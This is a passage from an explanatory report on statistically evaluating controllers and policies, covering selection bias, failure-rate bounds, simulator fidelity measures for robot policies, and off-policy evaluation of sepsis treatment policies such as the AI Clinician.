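where φ is the normal bell curve and the integral runs over all values of z. Multiplying by 5 gives about 12.5 points. On average, the winner scores 87.5% and is really no better than the rest. A rough check avoids the integral: the largest error has an even chance of exceeding z when Φ(z)^100 = 0.5, which happens at z = 2.46, or 12.3 points.

| Equally good candidates | Average inflation, in standard deviations | With a 5-point error |
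|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 points |

Scoring each candidate more accurately reduces the inflation more effectively than trying fewer candidates, which reduces it only slowly. If time in range varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 8 points, averaging 20 independent episodes per candidate cuts the scoring error to 1.8 points and the inflation among 100 candidates to 4.5 points.

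Real candidates differ in quality, so picking the best scorer usually finds a better controller as well as a luckier one. If the true values and the noise each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 17.7 points above the group's average. Half of that lead will come from real differences in quality and half from luck, but the winning score alone isn't enough to work out the split.

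The developer can remove the bias by running the winning controller again with new patients, meals and sensor noise. The new errors had no influence on the choice, so they average zero, and the expected score is the controller's true value. But if the winner fails and the developer tests the runner-up, then the third, until one passes, the new runs become another round of selection and the bias returns. Traders have the same problem when they try many trading rules on one price history.

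*RLiD* (2026), which trains language models to solve puzzles, shows one way to report selection honestly. It used three seeds for the main version, but one had already been used to choose the training recipe. It therefore also reports the result for the two fresh seeds alone, which was 91.3% of puzzles solved.

### What an average leaves out

Once the developer has frozen one controller, the remaining variation is between episodes, and a confidence interval for the mean gives very little information about it. In the earlier example, 2,000 independent runs gave an estimated average time in range of 81% ± 0.35 percentage points, but the standard deviation between episodes was 8 points.

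A tolerance interval is a range that contains a stated share of individual results, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence. As the number of runs grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, but the tolerance interval approaches the range that actually contains that share of results. In this example, that range would be about 68 to 94% if the results are normally distributed. Patterson and colleagues used tolerance intervals to describe how much trained agents differ, and the same method works for the episodes of one frozen policy.

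Averages can also favour the more dangerous of two controllers. For example, controller A might keep glucose in range 78% of the time in every 48-hour episode, while controller B manages 80% in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, B gives too much insulin, causes severe hypoglycaemia and keeps glucose in range only 60% of the time. B has the higher mean, at 79.6%, and its median and interquartile mean are both 80%. Yet over a year, or about 183 episodes, someone using B would have three or four episodes of severe hypoglycaemia. Averaging only the worst 5% of episodes reverses the ranking, with 72% for B and 78% for A.

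Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, make the same point with an imaginary robot cook. One policy makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while another makes a decent breakfast every day, and both have the same average score. Flageat et al. suggest ranking policies by their average score minus a penalty for spread, with the user setting the size of the penalty.

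But their main measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, doesn't work well for this example. It is the median distance between the individual results and their median. If a superb breakfast scores 100 and a burned one 0, the first policy scores 100 in 85% of its runs. Its median is therefore 100 and the median distance is zero, so the policy receives no penalty for the burned breakfasts. The standard deviation, which they also tried, would be about 36 points. The median absolute deviation resists outliers, which makes it a poor choice when the outliers are the danger. It is safer to define a failure in advance and count failures separately.

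### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose the frozen controller completes 300 simulated episodes without causing severe hypoglycaemia. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

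The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 300 runs, the limit is 0.99%, or about one failure in 100 episodes. If each episode lasts 48 hours, 300 runs without a failure are therefore compatible with nearly two severe events per wearer per year.

A certifier who wants a limit of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs. At the simulation speed Kovatchev reported, those runs would take one computer about a day and a half, compared with about 164 patient-years in people.

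Some papers quote slightly higher limits because they use two-sided intervals. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, for example, gives 7.1% for no successes in 50 runs, where 3/n would give 6%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the fault, the revised controller needs new runs, because repeating the 300 that guided the repair would prove little.

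The formula also requires the runs to be independent, but runs on the same virtual patient are not independent. Suppose the developer used the common software package with 30 virtual patients and tested the controller ten times on each. Each patient's ten runs share the same insulin sensitivity and all other bodily parameters, so a controller that is dangerous for that patient may fail in all ten. If the outcome depended only on the patient, the 300 runs would amount to 30 observations, and the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

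Most cases fall somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per patient and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same patient. With ten runs per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 55, which puts the limit near 5%. The 1% limit does still hold for the average failure rate across those 30 virtual patients, but none of them will ever wear the device.

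Dependence between runs also affects averages. If differences between patients account for half the variance in time in range, 2,000 runs spread over ten virtual adults give an interval of about ±4 percentage points, compared with ±0.35 if the runs were independent. More runs on the same ten adults would barely narrow the interval.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, advises counting whole runs instead of jobs, because each job starts from whatever state the previous one left behind. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), another robotics paper, tested five trained policies 100 times each. It calculated the standard error from the five policies' averages, because 500 trials of five policies are not 500 independent tests of the training method.

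Different seeds don't guarantee different conditions either. In *RLiD*, 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct puzzles, and 104 of the 124 distinct puzzles in the benchmark also appeared in the training pool. A certifier should therefore ask how many distinct patients and situations the test included, as well as how many seeds. The developer could instead run each of the 300 virtual patients in the full Virginia–Padova population once. A clean result would support the 1% limit much better than ten runs on each of 30, provided the developer hadn't used any of the 300 to train or choose the controller.

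## Measuring how well a simulator predicts the real system

The model gap, which robotics researchers call the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between simulated and real scores under the same conditions. To measure it, a developer has to run the same controller in simulation and on the real system, because more simulated runs can't reveal it. Robot arms suit this kind of test because a failed trial usually means a dropped object rather than an injury.

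Simulator fidelity is how closely a simulator's outcomes match the real system's for a given question. A diabetes simulator that models sleep accurately but meals poorly would have high fidelity for testing overnight control and low fidelity for testing doses at dinner.

### Four parts of fidelity

| Part | Robot arm | Insulin controller |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: how the system responds to an action | Weight, friction, how objects slip or tip | How quickly insulin lowers glucose |
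| Sensing: what the controller observes | Camera position, lighting, blur | Sensor noise, drift and lag |
| Actuation and delay: what happens between a command and its effect | Motor lag, number of commands per second | Late or missed pump doses |
| Other agents: people or programs that act on the same system | Someone who moves the object | A wearer who snacks or overrides a dose |

For a trading algorithm, other agents make up most of the system, since other traders may change their prices in response to its orders.

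A developer can check some of these parts separately. For *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of over 230,000 simulated indoor scenes, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) recorded a real arm picking up and pushing cubes of known weight, then adjusted the simulated arm until its motions matched. They compared the simulated masses of household objects with a language model's estimates, which is a much weaker check than weighing the objects.

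Which part of the simulator matters most depends on the controller. Kim's team tested π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Changing the brightness of the simulated lights had little effect, but covering the camera on the robot's wrist cut the policy's success rate to 2%. A simulator could therefore still be useful for testing this policy if its lighting is slightly wrong, but not if its wrist view is badly wrong.

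### Why realistic pictures are weak evidence

A simulator can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a workspace from a short video using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of small coloured blobs. The result looks realistic, but the simulator applies physics only to the robot, the movable objects and a flat ground plane. If the real workspace had a shelf beside the table, the simulated arm could pass through it.

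GSWorld, another recent simulator, also combines Gaussian splatting with a physics engine. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldComposer*, list it as supporting only rigid objects, so however good its pictures are, it can't test whether a robot can fold a towel. Their own simulator adds hinged objects, cloth and liquids. (They were comparing their product with its rivals, but this is an easy claim to check.)

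The problem is subtler in simulators that generate video instead of calculating physics. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training such a simulator and found that two of them produced plausible video that followed the robot's commands less faithfully. That is a serious fault in a test of a controller, because the score should depend on what the controller did.

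Appearance matters for a policy that works from camera images, because unfamiliar-looking images can make it fail for reasons unrelated to the task. But realistic images address only part of the sensing problem, and they don't show whether the simulator models friction, delay or other people accurately.

### Three ways to compare the scores

In a paired trial, a developer runs the policy once on the real system and once in the simulator, with the same objects in the same places and the same rule for success. Averaging over trials gives each policy a real score Y and a simulated score S. Researchers usually summarise the agreement between Y and S across several policies with one or more of three statistics.

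The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²]

Here i stands for a policy, and the bars mark averages over policies. A value of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relationship, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect decreasing one.

The Spearman correlation is the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank. If n policies have no tied scores, it simplifies to

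Spearman = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a policy's real rank and its simulated rank.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project on testing robot policies in simulation. It takes into account how much a ranking mistake would cost. For each pair of policies i and j:

V(i, j) = |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| if the simulated and real scores put i and j in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise

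MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

For each policy, the researcher finds the worst misordering that involves it, measures that misordering by the real difference in performance, and then averages over policies. Zero is the best value. Swapping two policies that differ by 40 points counts far more than swapping two that differ by one point.

All three statistics can be perfect even when the simulated scores are badly wrong. The table shows invented success rates for four policies in two simulators.

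| | Real, % | Simulator 1, % | Simulator 2, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30 | 50 | 32 |
| Policy B | 45 | 65 | 62 |
| Policy C | 60 | 80 | 58 |
| Policy D | 75 | 95 | 74 |
| Pearson | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spearman | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Average size of error | | 20 points | 5.5 points |

Every score in simulator 1 is exactly 20 points too high. The points lie on a straight line and the order is right, so a developer using these scores would choose the best policy. But if a certifier requires a 70% success rate, policy C passes with 80% in simulator 1, although it succeeds only 60% of the time on the real system.

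Simulator 2 does worse on all three statistics because it wrongly ranks B above C. The real difference between B and C is 15 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 15 + 15 + 0)/4, or 7.5 points. Yet simulator 2 correctly shows that only policy D clears 70%. A certifier therefore needs to know the size and direction of the errors as well as the correlation. A certifier who knew that simulator 1 was always 20 points too high could subtract 20, but would need real trials to learn that.

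### Robot studies from 2025 and 2026

Badithela and colleagues list studies going back to 2020 in which policy rankings in simulation matched real ones well. In one of these, SIMPLER, the simulated ranking of vision-language-action policies agreed with the real one after the developers fitted the simulated robot's motion to the real robot's and edited images to make the simulated and real scenes look more alike.

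Reported agreement is even higher for more recent simulators. Two of the comparisons below use RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at different sites test policies on real robots that share a hardware design.

| Study | Policies compared | Real trials | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, picking up objects | 8 or more, if no scores tied | 752 RoboArena picking tasks | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
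| Lu and colleagues, three tasks | 4, each at four levels of difficulty | 20 per configuration | Pearson 0.91 |
| Sato and colleagues, two tasks | 3 | 15 per policy and task | Pearson 0.98 and 0.99, MMRV 0 |
| Jeon and colleagues, many tasks | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |

The lower limit of eight policies for Kim's team follows from the Spearman formula. With seven policies and no ties, the highest correlation below 1 is 0.96.

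These correlations are calculated from very few policies, even when there are many trials. If simulated scores were unrelated to real ones, three policies would still come out in the right order one time in six, and four policies one time in 24. Three unrelated pairs of normally distributed scores would give a Pearson correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time. Eight policies provide much better evidence. Under the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies has a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 0.998.

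Lu's team plotted 16 points, but these come from only four policies, tested at difficulty levels ranging from familiar scenes and objects to unfamiliar ones. Policies generally do worse in unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and in the real world, so the correlation partly reflects that both kinds of test got harder together. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.91 would run from about 0.75 to 0.97 if all 16 points were independent, and from −0.4 to almost 1 if they held only as much information as four independent points. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases.

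The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ in performance. To widen that range, Sato's team added a policy trained from scratch. This makes sense for testing whether a simulator can separate good policies from bad ones. But a certifier may be comparing two good controllers with success rates of 88% and 92%, and a high correlation across policies ranging from very poor to very good doesn't show that the simulator can distinguish these two.

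Sato and colleagues are unusual in reporting the direction of the error. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in five of the six comparisons and equal to it in the sixth. With 15 trials, one extra success changes the rate by 6.7 points, so each difference amounts to one or two trials and could easily be chance, but the consistent direction is more convincing. A developer who used this simulator to decide whether a policy cleared a threshold would probably reject some policies that were good enough. This is safer than approving bad ones, but the error may not have the same direction on another task.

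The MolmoSpaces comparison can't show the direction. Its simulated test counts a pick as successful if the object rises by at least 1 cm, while the RoboArena scores include partial credit. The simulated scenes also aren't copies of the RoboArena scenes, so the trials aren't paired, and any difference in scores would combine the condition gap with the model gap. For opening and closing doors and drawers, the correlations were positive but had wider error bars because there were fewer real episodes.

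The simulated scores also depended on how Kim's team worded the instruction. An older policy called π0 came within 1 percentage point of π0.5 when the phrases were common in the policies' training data, but was 14 points behind with other phrases. Changing the protocol can therefore change how well simulated scores match real results, even if the simulator stays the same.

Kim and colleagues tested π policies trained mainly on real recordings. A policy trained inside the simulator could learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which would raise its simulated score without improving its real one. A correlation measured on policies trained mainly on real recordings may therefore not hold for policies trained in the simulator.

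### What happened when outsiders tested the simulators

In all four studies in the table, the people who built the simulator also measured its agreement with the real system. They know the simulator well and can fix problems that an ordinary user would miss. They also choose the tasks and policies, decide when to stop adjusting the simulator, and have an interest in a high correlation.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators. The researchers tested five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, both in simulation and on a real robot. They tested the policies under four kinds of change: the appearance of the scene, its layout, the wording of the instruction, and objects the policy had not seen before. In total, they ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

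| Simulator | Average Spearman | Average Pearson | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 3.0 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 6.0 points |
| SIMPLER (without the unseen objects) | 0.400 | 0.402 | 12.8 points |

These figures are much lower than those simulator developers reported for their own systems. The results behind the averages also vary widely. VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking exactly when the wording of the instruction changed, but its Spearman correlation was zero when the appearance of the scene changed. In the latter case, GR00T N1.7 came first on the real robot but fourth in the simulator, and the policy that came last on the real robot came second in the simulator. The five rank differences were 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, so their squares add up to 20 and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 20/(5 × 24) = 0.

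Part of the shortfall may come from noise in the real trials. The researchers ran each policy five times on each of the nine tasks under each kind of change, so each real success rate rests on 45 trials. Its standard error is up to about 7 points, enough to put two similar policies in the wrong order. A perfect simulator would therefore have scored below 1 in some of these comparisons. With five policies, a random ordering reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. SIMPLER may also have done worse because it was used outside the settings its developers had tuned it for. The comparison is a fair test of what a new user would get, but it doesn't refute the original result.

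The same study tested whether the changes that harmed policies most in simulation also harmed them most on the real robot. For each policy, the researchers rescaled the success rates so that the least harmful change scored 0 and the most harmful scored 1. On the real robot, unseen objects scored 1.00, a new layout 0.68, new wording 0.24 and a new appearance 0.01. The order was the same in REALM. In VLA-Arena, a new layout was the most harmful change and unseen objects scored 0.30, so a developer who relied on it would have worked on layout changes when unseen objects were the bigger problem.

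This comparison is more useful for certification than a single correlation because it identifies the conditions in which the simulator can be trusted. Comparing behaviour directly can also help identify them. Lu and colleagues ran one navigation policy in a real building and in a simulated copy. After aligning the two paths to allow for differences in speed, they found that the paths differed by less than 0.3 metres on average. Matching paths are stronger evidence than matching scores, because two runs can succeed by different routes, but one policy in one building is a small sample.

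The researchers also improved REALM's agreement with the real system by briefly training the policies on simulator data before testing them in simulation. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the MMRV halved. They warn that too much of this training makes a policy repeat fixed movements and hides how well it copes with new conditions. A little extra training is a reasonable way to stop unfamiliar graphics from distorting a benchmark's ranking, but it is a problem for certification because the retrained policy is no longer the frozen controller that the developer wants to deploy.

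None of these studies sets a threshold that a simulator must meet before anyone relies on it, although bank regulators set numerical thresholds for some risk models.

### Video models as test environments

Building a conventional simulator takes a lot of work, since somebody has to model every object and its physics. A learned world model avoids this by predicting the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. DreamerV3 and STORM, the Atari programs in the tests of different kinds of noise, trained their policies inside models of this sort. RoboWorld uses one as the test environment:

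1. The video model starts from a real photograph of a robot and its workspace.
2. The policy looks at the image and chooses an action.
3. The video model generates the next image, showing what it predicts the action would do.
4. The policy responds to the generated image, and the cycle repeats for 30 seconds.
5. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, watches the video and scores it from 0 to 5.

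During training, a video model normally predicts each frame from real earlier frames. In use, it predicts from frames it generated itself, so its errors carry into later frames and build up. Jeon's team reduced this problem by training the model on a mix of frames from real recordings and frames it had partly reconstructed itself. The real frames keep the link between actions and their effects accurate.

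The team ran 4,186 simulated episodes with eight policies, starting from the first images of real RoboArena episodes. This took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or under a minute and a half per episode. The correlation with the real leaderboard was higher than any conventional simulator's, except DREAM's on one of its two tasks, and DREAM's result covered only three policies. Agreement also improved with more episodes.

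The scoring method accounts for some of that agreement. Objects sometimes vanish from the generated video, and a pass-or-fail rule would count this as a failure by the policy. Jeon and colleagues instead had GPT-4o check the wrist camera's view for such errors, judge progress from the fixed cameras, and give credit for what the policy had achieved before the error. With pass-or-fail scoring, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

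Partial credit makes sense for ranking policies because it keeps the video model's mistakes from hiding the differences between them. It is less suitable for certification. If a robot picks up a cup and the cup then vanishes, the test provides no evidence about whether the robot can put it down. A certifier could count such episodes as missing, but if the video breaks more often during difficult movements, the remaining episodes will be easier than average. The developers say sustained contact with objects over long tasks is still a weakness, and many robot failures would matter there.

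The developers also used image editing to create starting scenes in places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. This shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order, which would also happen if the new surroundings had no effect on the video model's output. The developers take the correlation as a sign that the system could evaluate policies before deployment in such places, but that doesn't follow, because the comparison includes no real trials from a spacecraft or a mine.

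### Using a few real trials to correct many simulated ones

A developer who has run some paired trials can do more than report a correlation. The rectifier method of Badithela and colleagues uses the pairs to correct a much larger set of simulations:

corrected score = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 62% of 50 real trials and in 80% of the matching simulated ones. In 5,000 further simulations, it succeeds 78% of the time. The corrected estimate of its real success rate is 78 + (62 − 80) = 60%. The simulator's constant errors cancel because they raise or lower both simulated averages equally. This works only if the matched trials and the extra simulations come from the same range of conditions.

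Whether the correction is worth the trouble depends on its variance. Let σY² be the variance of real scores between trials, σS² the variance of simulated scores, and r the Pearson correlation between the two scores in a pair. This is a correlation across trials of one policy, and it can be low even when the correlation across policies is 0.98. With n pairs and N extra simulations:

variance of corrected score = σS²/N + (σY² + σS² − 2rσYσS)/n

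Simulated trials are quick to run, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. If the two variances both equal σ², the remaining term is 2σ²(1 − r)/n, compared with σ²/n from the real trials alone. The correction therefore reduces the variance only when 2(1 − r) < 1, or r > 0.5; below that, the simulated half of each pair adds more noise than it removes.

The developer can avoid this penalty by giving the simulation a weight, w:

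corrected score = w × simulated average + average of (real − w × simulated) over the pairs

With ample simulation, the variance is (σY² + w²σS² − 2wrσYσS)/n. It is smallest when w = rσY/σS, where it equals σY²(1 − r²)/n. This is never larger than the variance from real trials alone. If r is 0.8, the variance falls to 36% of its original value, so 50 real trials combined with simulation give the same precision as 50/0.36, or about 139, real trials alone.

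| Correlation within pairs | Value of 50 real trials, plain correction | Value of 50 real trials, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 139 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 513 |

These figures assume equal variances, unlimited simulation and a known best weight. In practice the developer must estimate the weight, often from the same few pairs, which can make the result look more precise than it is. Badithela's team tested an existing weighted method, using a second simulator in place of the real world so that they could closely approximate the true average. The method's intervals tended to miss that average more often as the number of simulations grew. The team preferred the plain correction, with intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

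### Why matched trials often disagree

Even a perfect simulator's outcomes can correlate weakly with real ones when runs are compared in pairs. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time from half of its starting positions and 50% of the time from the rest, and the simulator reproduces these probabilities exactly. With one real run and one simulated run from each position, the correlation between their outcomes will be only 0.19, because most of the variation is due to chance. Averaging 20 simulated runs per position removes much of the chance variation from the simulated results and raises the correlation to 0.40.

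That correlation is still below 0.5, but averaging also makes the simulated scores less variable. When the variances differ, the plain correction improves on real trials alone if r exceeds σS/(2σY). In this example, averaging 20 runs lowers the required correlation from 0.5 to about 0.24, so the correction now helps.

For each real starting position, Badithela and colleagues similarly simulated 20 positions within a 2 cm square around it and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seed in simulation and in the real tests, since one of their policies makes random choices. Their tests used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and samples of 60 pairs. The scores include partial credit, for example for grasping an object but failing to place it.

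| Policy and test | Correlation within pairs | Real score, % | Simulated score, % | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.70 | 24.6 | 18.8 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 98.3 | 93.2 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The correction helped in the first two tests because the variance of the differences was 52% and 65% of the variance of the real scores. The best possible weight would have given about 51% and 65%, so averaging over nearby positions had already achieved nearly all of the possible benefit.

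With unlimited simulation, these ratios imply reductions of about 48% and 35% in the number of real trials. The measured reductions were just over 25% and 20%. One reason for the shortfall is that the intervals have to be valid for small samples and for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, which makes them wider than the variance alone would suggest. For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 points.

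The third test is the most relevant to certification because the policy nearly always succeeded, and developers usually seek approval for controllers that rarely fail. The real scores hardly varied, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The variance of the differences was twice that of the real scores, and none of the corrected methods beat the real trials alone. Ordinary paired trials are least likely to help when a controller rarely fails. Dropping one difficult starting position was enough to move π0 from a useful correlation to none.

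The team had too few real objects with matching computer models, so for the extra simulations they took over 2,000 more models from a public collection and removed the types that had no real counterpart. In simulation, π0 scored 77.2% on these and 82.0% on copies of the real objects. If that difference is more than chance, the correction would put π0's real score near 78%, although it scored 82.5% on the real objects. The guarantee holds only if both sets of objects come from the same population, so a certifier should compare the two simulated averages before accepting a corrected figure.

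The team also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policies performed as well as possible, so a raw simulated score would tend to be too high. The correction can remove this bias if the developer fixes the simulator's settings first, because it uses real trials to measure the difference between simulated and real performance.

Pairing real and simulated trials is harder for an insulin controller than for a robot, because a developer can't reset a wearer's glucose, meals and insulin sensitivity the way a robotics team can put a toy tomato back in the same place. The developer would have to fit a virtual patient to each person using data from earlier days, feed in the recorded meals, and compare the simulated day with the real one. Fitting the virtual patient to the same day's glucose readings would make the two agree partly by construction, so the correction for simulator error would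 be too small.

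## Testing on past records instead of a simulator

For many treatments, including those for sepsis, nobody has a simulator that doctors trust. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Hospitals do have records of thousands of past patients, showing how each was treated and whether they survived. Developers use these records to estimate how patients would have fared under a new policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes the logging policy, which produced the data, from the target policy, which the developer wants to assess. The equivalent in trading is a backtest, which runs a trading rule on past prices.

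Real records avoid the errors in a simulator's equations. But the developer still needs outcomes for decisions that nobody made.

### Reweighting the patients whose treatment matched

Suppose doctors gave a drug to one in five of a group of similar patients, and a new policy would give it to all of them. The treated patients show how the whole group might have done, so each of them counts as five patients and the untreated ones count as zero. Importance sampling extends this idea to a series of decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimator:

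estimated value = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ

wₙ = product over all steps t of [πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)]

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the return for patient n, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death. At each step, sₜ is the patient's recorded condition and aₜ is the treatment they received. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and the bottom is the probability that the doctors would. Developers have to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the same records.

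Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This introduces some bias but usually makes the estimate much less erratic.

A small invented example shows how the weights can collapse onto a few patients. Sixteen patients each go through four decisions between two doses, covering all sixteen possible sequences, and the doctors choose each dose half the time. The new policy chooses its preferred dose 90% of the time. (Many policies recommend only one action, but developers often give the others a small probability so that one disagreement doesn't reduce a patient's weight to zero, as in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues.) A matching decision multiplies the patient's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

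| Decisions that match the new policy | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10.50 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.17 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.13 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.014 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Suppose four patients died: one with three matches, two with two matches each, and one with one match. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is then 91%. If the patient with four matches had also died, the estimate would be 25%.

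The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would provide about as much information:

effective sample size = (Σwₙ)² / Σwₙ²

The effective sample size equals N, the number of patients, when all the weights are the same. Here it is 16²/115.7, or about 2.2 patients. Longer treatments reduce it further because each decision multiplies the weights again. With 13 decisions instead of four, even 3,855 patients would give an effective sample size of only about six.

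Those dimensions come from a real dataset of intensive-care records. Gottesman's team trained a sepsis policy on some of the records and tested it on 3,855 other patients, who stayed for an average of 13 four-hour intervals. The policy recommended exactly one of 25 treatments at each interval, so a patient's weight fell to zero if the doctors ever chose a different one. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Their average stay was 3.7 intervals, because a short stay has fewer chances for a mismatch. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but the formula above can only give the same number or a lower one.

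One of their estimators also gave the best score to a policy of never treating anyone. The patients who match that policy are those whom doctors left untreated, and most of them were less ill to begin with. The weights are meant to correct for this by counting severely ill untreated patients many times over, but the correction fails because the records contain almost no such patients.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these weights. It trains a model to predict a patient's total future reward from their condition and current treatment, assuming that the new policy makes all later decisions. The target for each prediction is the recorded reward plus the model's prediction for the next step. The developer repeats the training until the predictions settle, then averages them over the patients' starting conditions. The model will also predict rewards for treatments that hardly anyone received,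 with very little data to support those predictions.

The two methods depend on the records including everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. If a doctor gave a high dose because of an unrecorded observation that the patient looked grey and confused, the drug will appear more harmful than it is. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can prove that the records include every such influence.

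### The AI Clinician and its critics

In 2018, a team from Imperial College London and several US institutions published the AI Clinician, the best-known policy of this kind. It grouped sepsis patients into 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The policy earned 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The team built 500 candidate policies from the records of one US hospital, chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones also had the lowest death rate.

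Using separate hospitals for the final test was a good way to remove the bias from choosing the best of 500 candidates, but it could not remove errors that the evaluation method produces on any set of records.

The result about matching doses is the weaker evidence. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already examined this kind of comparison with their own sepsis policy. They plotted death rates against the difference between actual and recommended doses, and the curve was lowest where the two agreed. But the curves for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment looked similar. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who die most often. Most of the other dose categories cover much smaller doses, so any policy that usually recommends one of them will appear to agree with the treatment of the survivors.

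Jeter and colleagues criticised the importance-sampling result in 2019, noting that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the repeated estimates. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients and can't be compared with the others. They argued that the AI Clinician's score couldn't have the same bias, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This argument rules out a score based only on untreated patients, but it doesn't show that the patients given most of the weight in its score were typical in other ways, such as length of stay.

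Another concern was that the policy might recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises the argument that the usual treatments for these patients have poor results because the patients are so ill, while a rare treatment may look good after a few lucky outcomes. Gottesman's team had seen this problem in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for severely ill patients. Komorowski and colleagues answered that they had allowed only treatments doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. The restriction is sensible, but 5% is a small share when decisions come in sequence. If each recommendation matches 5% of patients, three in a row match about one patient in 8,000.

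Komorowski and colleagues also used their model of patients to generate 2.5 million virtual stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the care it learned from, but it is little evidence that the model is accurate for treatments doctors rarely gave. Among the critics, Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the work with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so their failure to match the original results is weak evidence against those results.

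Both sides agreed that the policy needed testing on new patients before anyone used it. Komorowski and colleagues described it as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

### Newer policies and tests with doctors

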